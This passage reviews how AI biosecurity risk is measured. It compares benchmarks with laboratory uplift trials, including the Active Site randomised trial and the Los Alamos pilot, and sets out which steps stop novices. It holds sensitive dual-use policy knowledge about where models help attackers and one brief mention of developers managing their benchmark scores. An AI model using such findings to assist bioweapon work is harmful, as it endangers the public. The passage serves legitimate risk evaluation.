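Götting's most ambitious proposal is to use a few laboratory studies to calibrate many cheap tests. He borrows the idea from vaccine research, where scientists look for "correlates of protection", easily measured immune markers that predict how well a vaccine will protect people. A "correlate of uplift" would be a benchmark result that predicts how much a model helps people in a laboratory.

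Finding one would take several steps:

1. During an uplift study, researchers record what participants ask, what the model answers and what then happens at the bench.
2. They work out which failures came from wrong or missing advice, and which successes came from good advice.
3. They find or write benchmark tasks that test for the same advice.
4. They compare models, to see whether differences in benchmark scores match differences in uplift.

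The last step needs uplift results for several models, and very few exist. Götting thinks only one study so far is large enough to count, a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. Researchers could get more data from a single trial by comparing its individual steps, but a participant's success at one step also depends on skill, luck and how the earlier steps went. Another commenter on the essay notes that researchers would have to assume both that a newer model would have given better advice and that the participant would then have succeeded.

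Sudden jumps in usefulness and developers' incentives to manage their scores, both on Götting's list of failings, could each break even a strong correlation that held for earlier models. The proposal is a good reason to collect detailed records in every uplift study, but researchers cannot yet use it to convert a score on the Virology Capabilities Test into a rate of laboratory success.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) make a related defence in *BioTIER*. Their benchmark measures refusals, with 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for general users and 144 that it should answer. They argue that uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests that evaluators can run on every model, and that the two kinds of study complement each other. This argument is easier to defend for a refusal benchmark, which directly measures the behaviour that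 a safeguard should produce, than for a knowledge benchmark, whose link to harm is disputed. The endorsement is not independent, since the researchers work at SecureBio and Götting is one of the two senior authors.

### Redesigned benchmarks

Benchmark builders have also changed their tests, and some describe the old ones much as the critics do. Liu, Ho and colleagues complain in *LifeSciBench*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Tacit Labs, that most biology benchmarks ask narrow questions about knowledge, while real research is often ambiguous. They wrote 750 tasks meant to resemble that research.

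Ackerman and colleagues built their framework around a bacterial attacker's tasks, and ten biosecurity experts helped define its 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The team removed duplicates, questions about terrorism in general, and any that a person could easily answer without AI, which left 1,361. The last filter makes the benchmark account for uplift, because it excludes questions where AI would add little.

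Ackerman and colleagues give an example of what the structure adds. One model answers 40 of 100 questions and another answers 50, so the second looks riskier. But suppose the questions are sorted into ten groups, each measuring a different aspect of risk. The first model may have answered four in every group, while the second answered everything in five groups and nothing in the groups that measure potential damage and uplift. The totals alone would not show this difference. However, the published framework does not include the final prompts, and they left the question of which prompts indicate danger to later papers.

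Meta worked with outside experts on two tests that come closer to laboratory practice. For the first, the experts identified laboratory workflows relevant to dangerous agents and transferred them to less harmful organisms with similar properties. Its questions cover tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. For the second, experts wrote 60 full protocols for 15 low-risk stand-ins, and Meta used these protocols to create 400 questions about the order of steps, errors and omissions.

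Both tests are still multiple-choice, and the format seems to strongly affect scores. On the first test, the four models that Meta compared scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on questions with one correct answer, and between 28.7% and 42.2% on a separate set with several correct answers. Meta acknowledges that its tests do not cover every ability that could matter in real use.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two exploratory OpenAI tests that move further from the quiz format. In Bio-Probe, the model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have memorised the answers, but the sample is small. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must develop new methods in computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty.

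In a third test, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, a project that would take several weeks in reality. It had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance once the run had started. This answers the complaint that benchmarks pose only isolated questions. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which an amateur working alone would not have, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

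OpenAI also had two leading experts in pandemic science ask a version of the model without safeguards for ideas for new threats. They found it weak at combining known biology into creative or novel scenarios. Götting values this kind of negative result, but the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge, so the result offers less reassurance about an expert who knows what to ask.

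Some developers have tested a model's suggestions in a real laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that changes proposed by GPT-5 made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. This provides physical evidence that a quiz cannot, but it measures the quality of the model's ideas and doesn't show whether a novice could have carried them out.

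## What laboratory studies show about the gap

The two sides disagree about whether benchmark scores predict what people can do with a model. Until 2026 there was little evidence either way, because most public studies of people assessed only written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory test so far, a randomised trial by Active Site. The trial is close to an experiment that Luca Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, had imagined in 2024.

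### The Active Site trial

Between late June and late August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. Four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. After everyone had received four hours of training in using AI, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally stop dangerous biology requests.

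The novices attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, all with harmless materials. The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. The novices received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

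Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Results on individual tasks looked slightly better for the model group. In cell culture, 53 people with models succeeded (68.8%), against 42 without (55.3%), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended at least 35 sessions, but they did not correct for testing several tasks, so a single significant result is weak evidence.

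The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached every step except the final one in DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. Still, it suggests that models helped people get started and get further, even if they rarely helped them finish.

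The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio funded this wet-lab study, with further money from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum had one representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, and staff from all six of its member firms at the time helped with design or operations. The firms therefore had some influence over a study whose result could affect their safeguards. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. The team also registered its main outcome in advance and wrote its analysis code before learning who was in which group, which left little room to steer the result.

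### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine participants succeeded, four with models and five without, so a very small change could have reversed the result. Had two more people with models finished, the count would have been six to five, and the headline finding would have been that models helped.

Hong and colleagues give the ratio of the two success rates as 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In terms of people, against five successes in the internet group:

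- a ratio of 0.24 would mean about one success with models
- a ratio of 2.62 would mean about 13

The trial's results are therefore compatible with models seriously reducing a novice's chances of success and with models more than doubling them. Its significance test was similarly insensitive to small effects. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant, so even a doubling to ten would have fallen short.

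The trial did show that mid-2025 models would not let a large share of novices complete this work, contrary to what someone might have concluded from the benchmarks. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have meant about 31 successes in the model group. Outside experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% with models. Four people in that group succeeded, far fewer than either figure implied.

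Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. The same method gave 1.32 for the core sequence. These are the best available estimates of uplift in laboratory work, but the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval for a typical task includes no effect and a small negative effect.

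In a post on the website of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the trial's researchers proposes running a large trial about every six months because models now beat experts on most benchmarks. Benchmarks would still be run on each new model in between, and the trials would be used to check them. Four new frontier models came out during this trial. The proposal relies on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a bad result, which they cannot do once they have released a model's weights.

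The other lessons are more practical. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the post's estimate for LAB-Bench. People who could run it were scarcer than money, and four of them worked on it for over a year. Trials of expert teams will be harder to design and should start now. Developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. A trial may underestimate what a model can do in the world, since participants may be slow to learn to use it and other people may later build better tools around it.

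### A pilot with an easier task

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Their paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, such as a better written plan, from skill-based or "real" uplift, which lets an untrained person competently carry out a complex technical task. They argue that skill is often the main barrier in biology, and that most earlier studies had measured only knowledge.

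Ten laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab took part in the study. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Each had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model completed all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

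After a second attempt, the totals were four people with the model and three without. The final laboratory test detected the protein in samples from only three people with the model and two without, so the difference was one person by the study's definition of success. Staff had helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy, because people without AI could mostly do it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete. Active Site's core sequence nearly met that condition and produced only nine successes to analyse. A very hard task works well only if the models help a great deal. Both teams recommend dividing the task into stages, so that researchers have something to compare when few people finish.

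The pilot's observations are more useful than its counts. While designing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A benchmark question probably wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it arises only when someone is in front of a particular machine. Romero-Severson and colleagues want large laboratory studies to find such points of failure so that benchmark builders can turn them into repeatable tests. Götting's "correlates of uplift" are based on much the same idea.

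### Similar models, written questions

Novices did far better with AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested people on eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which were also available to Active Site's participants.

On questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, above the expert average of about 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them. Across all the tasks, the study reports that models made novices "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. Adjusted accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%.

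The study is less solid than its many questions suggest, because only ten people did all the question-based tests. Most of them had degrees in subjects such as English or psychology, and they switched between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did the longer computer-based tasks. On one of those, a multi-step virology design problem, the models gave no advantage. People without them scored 58.2%, and people with them scored 53.4%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper beforehand, so the result fits the idea that models helped on other tasks mainly by finding and explaining the right information. However, an error in the instructions makes this task hard to interpret.

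Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

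Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares the novices' 28% on the virology test with 55% to 61% for models alone. Those models were the latest at the time of the article, and the novices did not have them. A fairer comparison is with o3, which the novices could use and which scored 43.8% on the full test. They answered only 60 of the test's questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but they seem to have scored less than two thirds of what they could have by copying o3's answers.

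Benchmark scores therefore differ from laboratory results for two very different reasons. Some of a model's knowledge doesn't reach the user, even in desk-based tasks, and more is lost when the user tries to turn an answer into a working experiment.

### Missing tacit knowledge

Many biologists would have predicted the second loss. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. Someone has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and know what to change. Active Site's participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading about it.

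SecureBio's scientists think people overstate this barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a procedure reliably and spotting common failures take weeks to months. Adjusting a procedure to local conditions or diagnosing an undocumented failure can take years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

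One argument that the basic skills are learnable is that so many people have them, including the 7,500 students who enter a yearly synthetic biology competition. Most of those students had teachers, equipment and teammates, so they are weak evidence about somebody working alone. Active Site's trial is better evidence. Cell culture is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the trial's internet group learned to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth within eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI. But very few participants completed the whole core sequence, so people who can learn one skill in a few weeks may not be able to combine several.

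How this affects benchmarks depends on which kind of tacit knowledge people lack. Jia and colleagues separate judgement that experts could write down but seldom do from physical skills such as muscle memory. A written test like the Virology Capabilities Test can measure only the first. If a lack of physical skills is what stops novices, a model's higher score predicts almost nothing about what novices can do. But if they can learn those skills in a few weeks of practice, the model's knowledge and tests of it become important again.

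### Poor use of the models

Hong and colleagues also suspect that participants did not use their models as well as they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image, such as a photograph of a failed experiment, although the models could interpret pictures. Some participants hardly used the models. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

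Neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images predicted success in cell culture. This suggests that poor use was not the full explanation, because if it were, heavier users should have done better. The evidence is weak, however. People who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide a benefit, and these measures capture how much people used the models rather than how well they used them.

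The in silico study gives stronger support because the models' own scores show what the novices missed. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to make of conflicting answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is sensible on a test where the models beat the experts, but it is a poor strategy when the models are wrong and the user's experiment fails as a result.

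If much of the gap exists because novices use the models poorly, benchmarks overstate what today's novices can do but give a fair idea of what more skilful users could do with the same model. The gap would then shrink as people gain experience and developers improve their products, even if benchmark scores stayed the same. Developers would need to test models with prompts written by real novices as well as prompts written by experts.

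### Wrong advice

In November 2026 SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), which attributes more of the gap to the models. It re-examines Active Site's transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited a model well.

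According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 then succeeded, which made it look as if the others had failed for lack of practical skill. But many had requested several pieces, with the correct ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's last attempt instead:

| Stage reached | People with models |
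|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not succeed, 31 had an approach that could not have worked, regardless of their lab skill. The other 17 had a workable approach but still failed. Counting only people with a workable approach raises the success rate at the bench from 12 of 56 (21%) to 12 of 29 (41%).

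Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did but still only a third of the model group. Correct choices would not have solved the problem of virus production, another task that few people completed. The counts cover only the model group, so they do not show whether the internet group chose better. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison relied on coding that Rodriguez and colleagues have now corrected for the model group.

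The transcripts show models frequently giving wrong advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed incorrect sequences and materials. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, points out in the same article that a user who needs a model's help cannot tell when the help is bad. Wrong advice and missing expertise therefore make each other worse, because an expert would have caught many of these errors.

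This explanation reflects worst on existing benchmarks but also offers the most hope for better ones. Active Site had picked its models partly for their scores on benchmark questions about DNA assembly, and its planning assumed that 85.5% of the people using them would complete that task, but only about 16% did. The questions evidently did not measure how the models would perform when a novice described the problem badly or incompletely. But choosing pieces of DNA is a written problem with a checkable answer, so a benchmark can test it using prompts that novices actually wrote.

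Rodriguez and colleagues have begun to do this. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poor prompts much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable, since better advice would remove an obstacle that stopped at least 31 people. But they are predicting how people will perform from a test of models, and that kind of inference failed in 2025. The newest benchmark scores do not settle the question either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump in capability. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, which could test the prediction directly.
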